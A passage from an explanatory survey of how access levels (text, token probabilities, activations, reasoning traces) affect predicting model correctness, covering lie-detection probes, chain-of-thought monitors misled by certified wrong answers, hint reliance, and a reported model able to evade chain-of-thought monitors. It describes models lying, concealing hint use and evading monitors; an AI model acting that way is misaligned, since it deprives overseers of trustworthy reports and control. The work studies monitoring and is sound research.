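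The researchers plot their results as level curves, like the contour lines on a map. One axis shows the level of access and the other the number of transcripts, and each curve joins combinations with the same score. If a curve slopes, an evaluator can make up for less access with more data. If it runs parallel to the data axis, more data doesn't change the score.

For Mistral, the text and token probabilities give a score of 0.883 with 3,000 transcripts, and adding the first hidden level gives 0.884 with only 180. An evaluator without activations could therefore make up for their absence by grading about 2,800 more replies. For Gemma, 3,000 transcripts without activations (0.932) match 100 with them (0.930). For Qwen, more grading does not make up for missing activations within the range tested, because 3,000 transcripts without them give 0.884 and 100 with them give 0.983. An access rule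 based on Qwen would require activations for the same task on Gemma, where grading more replies would be enough.

The reader's size mattered little. With 3,000 transcripts, a network 25 times as large improved the average score by at most 0.035 at any level. But the smallest networks were unstable when data was scarce. In the worst case, for Qwen with 100 transcripts and the first hidden level, changing only the random starting point produced scores with a standard deviation of 0.131. An evaluator who fits such a network only once could easily rank two levels in the wrong order.

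Whether more queries or more access helps more also depends on the task. In two other tasks, Goyal and colleagues audited small classifiers with five inputs. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, a common measure of fairness. For larger readers, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. The other task was to detect whether a developer had reported the classifier's real response or its response to a different input. With only the yes-or-no prediction, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data the reader had. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first one 0.05.

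### Why every score is a lower bound

Each score is only a lower bound on how well correctness can be predicted at that level of access, because a better reader might exist. Goyal and colleagues showed how loose such a bound can be by fitting logistic regressions to 3,000 transcripts, first with the compressed activations and then with the full vectors.

| Mistral, logistic regression | First hidden level | All levels | Apparent gain from deeper layers |
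|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed activations | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.021 |
| Full activations | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

The results from the networks had suggested that Mistral differs from the other models because its deeper layers keep adding information. With the full vectors, most of the gain from adding those layers disappears. The layer nearest the output already contained nearly all the information useful for the prediction, but compression had removed some of it.

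The bound for text is probably even looser. Anyone who knows that Bishkek is a city can see that Llama's reply about cuisine is false. Since every lie in the set is a wrong answer to an easy question, a capable language model could probably detect nearly all of them from the question and reply. A small network given compressed word counts lacks this knowledge. The gap of 0.118 therefore measures what activations add for a weak text reader, and a strong one might gain nothing from them. This is consistent with Algaba and colleagues' finding that the value of summaries and traces depends on the reader's strength.

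Logistic regression did about as well as the networks on nearly every combination of model and level, so a linear predictor would have been good enough here. The largest difference was on Qwen's text, where logistic regression scored 0.823 and the best network size scored 0.855. Both scored almost 1 with the first hidden level. The measured gain from text to that level, on the same replies, was therefore larger with logistic regression (0.174) than with networks (0.141).

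The averages in the tables are safer for comparing levels than the level curves, which plot the highest test score from 64 fits. For Mistral's text with networks of 2,000 weights, the best fit scored 0.806 and the average was 0.777. Some of that difference is luck, because the fits used different test statements, so the best score may exceed what the reader can reliably achieve.

### When the lies are of another kind

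Goyal and colleagues then applied the same networks, without refitting them, to three other kinds of lie. In one, a user who states a harmful aim asks a multiple-choice question, and the model answers with a different letter than it normally does. In another, the model tells such a user that it doesn't know an answer it does know. In the third, it describes itself as the opposite of what it usually claims to be, for instance as selfish instead of supportive.

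With 3,000 transcripts and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. For wrong letters, deeper access even made things worse:

| Model | Text | Adding token probabilities | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.411 | 0.570 | 0.492 |
| Mistral | 0.455 | 0.558 | 0.471 |
| Qwen | 0.530 | 0.762 | 0.743 |

The decline after the token probabilities exceeds the statistical uncertainty for Llama and Mistral but not for Qwen. On the other kinds of lie, full access usually gave a higher score than text. For lies about the model itself, it raised the score from 0.725 to 0.806 on Llama and from 0.654 to 0.793 on Gemma.

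The researchers suggest that eight summaries of token probabilities describe the model's uncertainty in a fairly general way, while activations contain many details specific to the training lies. For example, a reader can learn to recognise the instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model gives a wrong letter under its default system prompt. Two results fit this explanation. On Llama, the loss was smallest for lies about the model itself, where the system prompt sometimes does tell the model to lie. More training data also made transfer worse at the hidden levels. With full access, the average score on new lies fell from 0.701 with 300 transcripts to 0.668 with 3,000, while the score on the original lies kept rising. But the study doesn't test the explanation directly, and the replies also changed in form, from a sentence or two in training to a single character for a wrong letter.

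A good transfer score can also be misleading. On false denials of knowledge, the reader for Qwen scored 0.870 with full access. Nearly all the lies were phrased as denials, but only 47 of the 2,000 honest replies were, so a reader could do well by telling "I don't know" from "yes". When the researchers kept only the denials, the score fell to 0.624.

### Several readers on the same reasoning traces

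Goyal and colleagues changed the size of their networks but not the general type of reader. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared different types of reader on nine tasks, most of them about reasoning by Qwen3-32B. The readers included a linear probe, an attention probe (which learns which tokens in the trace to give more weight), a word-count classifier, and GPT-5.2 as a monitor, with or without a few labelled examples. None of the tasks is to predict correctness, and several use unfinished traces. The tasks described here use complete traces and report g-mean squared, where guessing scores at most 0.25. The two tasks about outside influence use a slightly adjusted version of this score.

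In one task, the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the reader has to tell whether the model followed the professor or reached that answer independently. The researchers tested each reader on questions like those in its training data and then on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Reader | Familiar questions | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
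| Word counts | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The linear probe scored 0.66 on familiar questions and fell moderately on PIQA. An evaluator who tested only familiar questions would have chosen GPT-5.2 and ranked the attention probe below the word counts, but the attention probe came first on PIQA. The PIQA test had only 20 questions, so this reversal could be partly chance. The write-up describes the familiar questions inconsistently, first as moral dilemmas and elsewhere as science and medical questions, so it is hard to judge how much PIQA differs from them.

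GPT-5.2's score still fell by 0.31 in this version of the test, even though it had no training examples to overfit. Some of the drop must therefore come from the new questions being harder to read, or from a cut-off that no longer suited them. A lower score on a new domain doesn't by itself show that a reader learned the wrong thing.

In another task, a user states an opinion on a moral dilemma, and the reader has to tell whether the model agreed only because the user held that opinion. On familiar dilemmas, the linear probe scored 0.809 and GPT-5.2 with examples scored 0.825. On a new task about sarcasm, both fell to about the level of guessing, and the score of the reader that used word counts fell the least. AUROC fell less than g-mean squared, which suggests that the readers still ranked the traces correctly to some extent but that the cut-offs from the dilemmas were wrong for the sarcasm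 task. The same problem appeared when readers trained on moral dilemmas predicted from a maths trace whether the model would later report more or less confidence than usual. The attention probe had an AUROC of 0.6 but a g-mean squared near zero, because it put almost every trace on one side of the cut-off.

No reader did well at telling whether a trace led to the model's usual answer or to a rarer one. Even on familiar questions, the best reader was only 0.26 above guessing. Word counts changed least between familiar and new questions, scoring 0.246 and 0.241, but neither score is better than guessing.

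Across the seven main tasks, the probes and word counts did slightly better on average than GPT-5.2 on new domains, though no reader was best on every task. However, the researchers put more effort into the probes than into GPT-5.2. They tuned each probe extensively and had 6,456 labelled training traces for the opinion task alone, while they gave GPT-5.2 at most a few examples and tried several versions of the prompt. Ivanova and colleagues say they don't expect to have found the best prompt or model.

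The researchers abandoned a design in which the professor's hint could be wrong, because monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96, and used only correct hints instead. With wrong hints allowed, the monitors could often solve the task by checking whether the model's answer was right, so higher levels of access may add little when the reader is this strong.

### Moving a correctness predictor to another model

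Bakker and Louizos (2026) predict correctness in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, and test whether a probe fitted on one model works on another. Ordinary probes can't be transferred this way because two models may have activation vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same position in the vector means something different in each model. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have vectors of equal length, but ordinary probes moved between them did no better than guessing on the study's tasks other than predicting correctness.

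Their method describes each run by its position relative to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For maths, they took 300 questions as anchors and recorded each model's activations on all of them. For a new run with activations *u* and an anchor with activations *v*, they compute the angle between the two vectors:

*s*(*u*, *v*) = arccos(*u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|))

Each run is represented by 300 angles, one between its vector and the vector for each of 300 anchor questions. Every model uses the same questions in the same order, so each weight of a linear probe still applies to the same question when the model changes. The vectors combine all layers, so layers don't have to be matched between models. Using the probe on a new model only requires running that model on the anchor questions, without grading its answers.

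The maths test used four models with 4 to 12 billion weights. The probes used average activations from the first 128 tokens of each solution to predict, before the solution was complete, whether the final answer would be correct. The anchored scores for other models come from the probe that had transferred best among the models with graded answers.

| Probe trained on MATH and tested on | Ordinary probe | Anchored probe |
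|---|---|---|
| MATH, same model | 0.779 | 0.818 |
| MATH, another model | Not usable | 0.780 |
| GSM8K, same model | 0.630 | 0.753 |
| GSM8K, another model | Not usable | 0.705 |
| MATH, gpt-oss-20b | Not usable | 0.524 |

An anchored probe transferred from another model did as well on MATH as an ordinary probe trained on the target model. When the questions changed to GSM8K, the anchored probe's performance dropped much less than the ordinary probe's. However, the ordinary probe used only one layer, at 80% of the model's depth, while the anchored probe used all of them, so some of the anchored probe's advantage may come from the additional layers rather than the anchors.

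Ashuach and colleagues found that models tend to fail on the same questions, so question difficulty could also explain much of the transfer. Bakker and Louizos don't compare runs on the same question, so their results can't show whether their probes detect anything besides difficulty.

The failure on gpt-oss-20b shows that a method can transfer well between two models on one task and fail between the same two on another. In the maths test, the transferred probe scored close to guessing, although a probe trained on gpt-oss-20b's own activations reached about 0.785, so those activations did contain a signal. The same method had transferred well to gpt-oss-20b on multiple-choice trivia, where the probe predicted which option was right, not whether the model would choose it. Bakker and Louizos note that gpt-oss-20b was the only external model in the maths test that sends each token through a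 selection of specialised subnetworks, which may have contributed to the failure, though the model differs in other ways too.

### Choosing readers and testing transfer

An evaluator should fit more than one reader at each level. For the text levels, a word-count classifier and a language model make a good pair because only the language model can draw on knowledge of the subject. For token probabilities and activations, comparing a logistic regression with a small neural network will show whether the linear form matters. The evaluator can use validation questions to pick the best reader at each level, but should also report the gain for each reader separately. If activations improve on the word-count classifier by 0.10 but don't improve on the language model, the text contained enough evidence and the word counts did not capture it.

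Evaluators should put the same effort into tuning at each level of access. Goyal and colleagues tried the same grid of up to 12 settings at nearly every level and chose among them by the same cross-validation. This is fair for settings, but their check with full activations shows that it doesn't cover how the features are built. The same search can still favour a level that gets full vectors over one that gets a rough compression. A language-model reader should be tuned too. The evaluator can compare several prompts on the validation questions and then fit a logistic regression to the reader's confidence scores, so that it learns from the same graded runs as the other readers.

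The evaluator also needs to plot scores against training size. With 3,000 training runs, the evaluator could fit a predictor for each level of access on 100, 300, 1,000 and all 3,000 runs, drawing whole questions at random and keeping the test set fixed. Repeating the draw several times at each size shows how much a score varies by chance. If the curves for two levels run parallel, the gap between them is probably stable. If they are still converging at 3,000, the gap applies to that amount of data and may be smaller with more graded runs. The plot should also give the number of distinct questions, since more runs on the same questions may add little.

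Before ranking the levels of access, the evaluator should test each level's predictor on a new domain with its weights and cut-off unchanged, for example by fitting it on maths and testing it on medicine. AUROC shows whether the predictor still ranks runs well, and g-mean squared or a false-alarm rate shows whether the cut-off still works. Fitting a second predictor on the new domain helps explain a bad score. If the second one scores well, as it did for gpt-oss-20b, the signal is present and the original predictor failed to transfer. If both score badly, the new questions offer little signal at that level. When the order of the levels differs between domains, the evaluator should report each domain's ranking separately, because an average would hide the difference.

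A predictor moved to another model needs a similar test, but the test can be small. With 50 correct and 50 wrong runs, all on different questions, a predictor that does no better than chance will have an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples. A test of this size is too imprecise to compare two good predictors, but it can distinguish an AUROC near 0.52 from one near 0.78.

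## What a correctness score shows about monitoring and what it does not

In the invented example with 1,000 runs, adding the trace to the answer raised the AUROC for correctness from 0.62 to 0.69. This gain is evidence that the trace helps outsiders predict which answers are wrong. It does not show whether the trace helps with other kinds of monitoring, such as finding the step where the reasoning went wrong or detecting misconduct (for example, sabotaging a task or following a hint without admitting it).

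Each of these abilities needs its own labels. An answer key supplies the labels for correctness, but someone has to read the reasoning to mark a faulty step, and a test of misconduct needs runs in which the model is known to have misbehaved. An evaluator can also have one ability without the others. A word-count predictor might rate the answer of 1 to the greatest common divisor question as probably wrong because the trace is unusually short, but it could not locate the false remainder of 11.

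### Right answers with faulty reasoning

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* tests whether monitors that seem good at finding errors are checking the reasoning or only the conclusion. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved the 79 physics questions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the correct answer despite a false step. Eight language models then judged whether each solution contained an error and, if so, where the first error was.

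The monitors judged every solution under three conditions. Their mean balanced accuracy was 0.637 without the reference answer, 0.712 with the answer presented as an unverified suggestion, and 0.796 with the answer certified as correct. The last prompt included a warning that a solution can reach the right result and still contain a false step.

All of the improvement in finding physics errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the certified answer raised the share that monitors flagged by 0.299. On the 24 solutions with correct answers and a false step, the share changed by −0.083, with a 95% interval from −0.196 to 0.030. This gives no evidence of improvement, though 24 solutions are too few to establish a decline.

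Comparing a solution's answer with the certified one takes little skill. Qwen3-32B was close to guessing without the certified answer, with a balanced accuracy of 0.528, but flagged 96.2% of the solutions with wrong answers when given it. Fable 5, the best monitor in the study, flagged 98.8%. Among solutions with correct answers, where the comparison doesn't help, the certified answer raised mean balanced accuracy only from 0.586 to 0.597.

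Monitors also identified the exact step of the first error in 37.9% of flawed solutions with the certified answer, compared with 26.1% without it. But they placed the error too late in 34.7% of flawed solutions, up from 20.9%. The researchers think the monitors may have worked backwards from the conclusion, though the experiment can't confirm this.

Labeling the first false step is also hard for people and models. When the physicists and a separate group of language models both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. The labels used to score error-finding are therefore much less certain than those used to score predictions of correctness.

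Most of the 24 hidden errors did not affect the result, so missing them would often not harm a user. One that did matter was in a question about a mute on a violin bridge. The model had to determine whether the last of three listed parameters, a resonance frequency, would rise or fall. It answered "down" because an amplitude would decrease, but that was a different parameter. The frequency also falls, because the mute adds mass, so the answer was right by luck.

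### Swapping the certified answer

The swapped-answer test described earlier gives stronger evidence because it compares monitors' verdicts on the same solution under different conditions. When the prompt presented a flawed solution's wrong answer as correct, monitors flagged the solution 39 percentage points less often than when they had no reference answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first error without a reference answer. Monitors passed the solution in 98 of these cases when the prompt presented the wrong answer as correct, but in only two when it presented the true answer.

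In a reverse test, the researchers took 50 sound solutions and gave the monitors a wrong answer labeled as correct, which another model had produced for the same question. The monitors flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they were given the true answer. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, they marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong, although the reference labels show no error there.

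Stronger monitors also missed most of the flawed solutions when the prompt certified their wrong answers as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 26.8% of them, compared with 84.1% when it had no reference answer. Fable 5 flagged 19.2%, compared with 83.3%.

The researchers point out that trusting a certified answer can be rational. If the certificate is reliable, agreement with it is good evidence that the solution is sound. But it is a mistake to report the resulting score as a measure of the monitor's ability to check reasoning.

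This can happen even if nobody swaps answers on purpose, because answer keys contain errors, as the review of the physics questions showed. If a model gives the same wrong answer as a faulty key, a monitor that relies on the key will tend to pass the solution. A reader that has memorised the answers to a public benchmark might behave similarly even if the evaluator never gives it the key. An evaluator who uses a language model as the reader should therefore include some new questions whose answers it cannot have seen.

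### Reading one step at a time

Monitors did slightly worse when they read a solution one step at a time. This gave them more chances to raise an alarm, which could add false alarms but should also reduce missed errors. Instead, the share of missed errors rose from 38.3% to 42.2%, so false alarms can't be the whole explanation. Hiding the later steps, including the conclusion, probably removed useful evidence. The researchers caution that the test doesn't isolate the cause, because it made three changes at once: it hid the later steps, split up the text and asked for more verdicts.

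A monitor meant to stop a model before it acts has to decide before the model has written its conclusion. The access comparison uses complete runs, so its scores may overstate how well the same reader would do in real time.

### What a final-answer label leaves out

A probe trained on correctness gets the same label for every wrong run, however the run failed. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for differences that this label hides. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on hard maths problems. For each wrong run, they restarted the model from about every second step of the trace, usually 8 or 16 times, and recorded how often it still reached the right answer.

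This sorted the wrong runs into three groups. In some, the model almost never succeeded from the beginning. In others, it could succeed from points up to a certain step but almost never from later ones. In the rest, it could still succeed from every point tested.

The researchers then trained a small transformer as a probe on final-answer labels. It read the activations of all the steps so far, so it was more flexible than a linear probe. They counted a wrong run as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct.

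| Type of wrong run | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance from the start | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost at one step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Still recoverable at every tested step | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The probe had respectable overall scores, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models and well-calibrated probabilities. It could still miss most errors, because wrong runs were the minority and a 50% cut-off was therefore lenient. A classifier using eleven features of the text had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77, so the probe's lead was smaller than 0.05, the minimum meaningful gain the researchers had set in advance.

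The 8B probe missed a larger share of the runs that were lost at one step than of the recoverable runs. The difference was 12.5 percentage points after the researchers controlled for trace length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer and the model's chance of success at the start. For the 4B model it was 3.7 points, below the minimum of 8 that they had set for an effect. Probes may miss more of the runs lost at one step because a model's activations are similar whether it has settled on a wrong answer or a right one. The study doesn't test this, but it would fit the earlier evidence that probes partly measure confidence.

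The 8B probe trained on final answers gave a run lost at one step a higher correctness score than a recoverable run in 76% of pairs. A second probe, trained on how often the restarted runs succeeded, did so in 40% of pairs and therefore usually scored the recoverable run higher. Both probes used activations from the same layers, so a probe can produce either ranking from these activations. Subhnil and colleagues don't attribute the reversal to the labels alone, because the probes also differed in design and training schedule.

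The researchers also tried to locate the step at which a run was lost. Because this step typically comes 70% to 75% of the way through, they compared their probes with a rule that always picks a point at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. For the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the right one in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained to find the step came that close in 46.3% of cases on average and did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the 8B model, they tested only one type of probe, which reached at most 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

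The activations may still contain the information. Averaging several probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two versions. The labels were noisy because each depended on a small number of restarts, and the researchers think this noise is the main limit on the scores. Still, an AUROC of 0.81 for correctness did not come with a useful ability to find the step that caused the failure.

"The faulty step" also means something different here than in the physics study. The physicists marked the first false statement, even if the model corrected it later. Subhnil and colleagues marked the step after which the model almost never recovered, which may not contain the first false statement. A claim about finding errors is therefore ambiguous unless it includes the definition used.

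### The same levels with another target

Ferreira and colleagues compared how well a model's reliance on a hint can be detected from its answers, traces and activations. The hint was an added sentence in which the user suggested an answer, always the correct one. A run counted as relying on the hint if the model gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it.

Every run that relied on the hint therefore ended in a correct answer, so a perfect predictor of wrong answers would flag none of them.

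The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.2 1B when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers trained the probe and the fine-tuned reader on the same kind of questions as those in GSM8K and ECQA (a set of common-sense questions), then tested them on those two datasets and on SVAMP and SIQA. The GSM8K and ECQA figures are calculated from the reported changes between datasets, so they may be off by 0.01.

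| Reader | GSM8K (maths) | SVAMP (maths) | ECQA (common sense) | SIQA (social situations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that checks whether the answer matches the hint | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Prompted language model with the trace | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned language model with the trace | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Probe on activations at the answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

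On maths, reading the trace worked about as well as probing the activations, but on the other questions the probe was clearly better. This seems to be because a model that relies on a hint in maths often visibly contradicts its own working. In one run, the model calculated 16/20 × 100 = 80 in its trace and then answered 60. The answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of the runs that relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On ECQA, the model could often write plausible support for the suggested option, so the trace failed to mention the chosen option in only 26% of the runs that relied on the hint, compared with 7% of the others.

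To test this explanation, the researchers took the ECQA runs that relied on the hint and gave them reasoning from unrelated questions, which forced a mismatch. The fine-tuned reader's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

The table can't show how much a trace would help a reader that already makes good use of the answer, because the only answer-level reader for this model was a simple matching rule. Other models in the study wrote no readable reasoning. For these, a fine-tuned reader given the question, hint and answer scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on SVAMP, probably because it could recognise questions that the model would have failed without help. The study also covers only one small base model, which the researchers had fine-tuned to rely on hints. Still, it shows that the ranking of access levels can change with the subject even when the target stays the same. An evaluator should be at least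 as cautious about applying a ranking for correctness to misconduct as about applying it to a new subject, especially since the lie detectors described earlier lost much of their accuracy on new kinds of lie.

### A monitor that did not need the trace

Li and colleagues instead tested incorrect hints, telling DeepSeek-14B that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option. Across 398 questions, the model gave the suggested option 112 times, including 48 where it had answered correctly without the hint.

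A monitor based on GPT-5.4 received the question, trace, answer and answer key for 22 cases. The hint had changed the answer in half of them, and the monitor classified all 22 correctly. A rule that used only the answer did too, because every changed answer was the wrong one the hint suggested and every other answer was right. The perfect score is therefore no evidence that the trace helped.

In this test, predicting a wrong answer is the same as detecting reliance on the hint, but in the study by Ferreira and colleagues a predictor of wrong answers would have been useless for this because the type of hint was different. An evaluator can't assume that correctness is a good proxy for a kind of misconduct without knowing how that misconduct affects the answer.

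The monitor's success did not explain the behaviour either. Li and colleagues ran seven tests to find a small part of the model that controlled its response to the professor. In each test, they copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. None of the tests established that such a part exists. The traces mentioned the professor in 73% of the cases examined, but the researchers couldn't show that these mentions reflected how the hint affected the answer.

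In their study of security flaws, the pattern was reversed, and the monitor failed even though the activations contained evidence. Probes detected whether the model's text contained certain steps of a security analysis, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, although word-based classifiers did about as well. When the researchers removed the component that the probe used to detect the step of identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random components. This is modest evidence that the component influenced the answer. The jury of language models still couldn't grade the analyses reliably.

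The choice of jury was part of the problem. When the jury used models from three companies instead of only OpenAI's, it correctly judged whether an analysis was fully correct 71% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common verdict. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that a monitor may fail more because of the limits of the model reading the trace than because the trace lacks evidence.

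### Correctness as a substitute for misconduct

Correctness is useful for studying monitoring partly because models often make errors naturally and an answer key is already available. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* adds that deployed models rarely misbehave on demand and that a flaw planted by researchers may not resemble one that a model would produce. Some natural errors also share an important feature with misconduct. When a model reaches the right answer through a false step, just as when it exploits a loophole in a test, the output looks acceptable although the process was unsound.

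One argument against treating a correctness score as evidence about monitoring is that honest mistakes may look different from concealment. None of the models in the physics study was trying to evade a monitor. A model that makes an honest mistake may leave a false equation in its trace or assign a low probability to a doubtful token, but a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer could assign high probabilities to its tokens and leave the evidence out of its trace. The signs that help predict ordinary errors would then be missing from the runs that matter most for safety.

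Poor results at predicting correctness also don't imply poor results at detecting misconduct, because a trace can show that a model relied on a hint even when the trace adds little to a strong reader's prediction of correctness.

Predicting correctness is therefore a sensible way to compare access levels when the concern is ordinary errors, and to check that the data, features and predictors work. An evaluator concerned about misconduct also needs runs with known misconduct, even if there are far fewer of them, and should report the results on those runs separately.

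### One model at one time

A trace's usefulness for monitoring can also change when a company releases a new model. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought compared with earlier models. According to The Stack, a technology news site that quotes the card, monitorability with full context was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Longer traces are generally easier to monitor, but since this comparison was made at similar lengths, Astra probably did not score lower only because it wrote less.

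OpenAI says in a safety overview of Astra that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and its evaluations suggest that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

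These evaluations concern misbehaviour, so Astra's traces may still predict correctness as well as those of earlier models. But the decrease shows that a result for one model may not apply to its successor, so an evaluator who measured the value of trace access on GPT-5.6 Sol would have to repeat the measurement on Astra.

### What a report should state

Li and colleagues propose that any claim about oversight through reasoning traces come with a short "licensing statement". It lists the property claimed, the material examined and each link between the evidence and the conclusion. Researchers mark a link as supported if they tested it successfully, unsupported if a test failed or was inconclusive, and assumed if they did not test it. A conclusion is licensed if every link it needs is supported, conditionally licensed if at least one is assumed and none is unsupported, and not licensed if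 any is unsupported.

In the paper's example, a university may use the monitor to flag answers swayed by an authority in cases like those tested, but it may not present the trace as a true account of how the model reached its answer. The example also shows why a statement needs a strong comparison. The main statement marks the monitor's link as supported because the monitor classified 22 of 22 cases correctly, against a baseline of 50%. Only the full version in the appendix adds that a rule using the answer alone did equally well.

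A report on how much access helps to predict correctness should state:

- the property predicted, how the evaluator labelled it, and how many errors they found when checking the answer key
- the model's exact version and settings, and the date of the runs
- how the evaluator chose the questions, the numbers of questions and runs, the share of wrong answers, and the treatment of unfinished runs
- what each access level contained, whether the reader saw the prompt, and which model and instructions produced any summaries
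- every reader tested, including its version, training data and tuning, and whether it saw or could have memorised the answers
- the score at each level on the same test runs, with an interval for each difference that takes account of repeated questions, and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate if someone will use the reader as an alarm
- the scores of simple alternatives, such as a question-only baseline, trace length, or a rule that uses only the answer
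- the within-question comparison, and any tests on new subjects or other models
- which conclusions the evidence supports, which ones failed a test, and which ones nobody has tested, with a test that could settle each of these

In the invented example, the evaluator could claim that the trace improved this reader's ranking of runs from this model on questions like those tested. The evaluator would not have tested whether the trace helps someone find faulty steps or detect misconduct. Under the proposed standard, a claim that it helps with either could still count as "conditionally licensed", because the untested link is assumed. That label could sound like partial support, so the report should state that the evaluator has no evidence about either ability.
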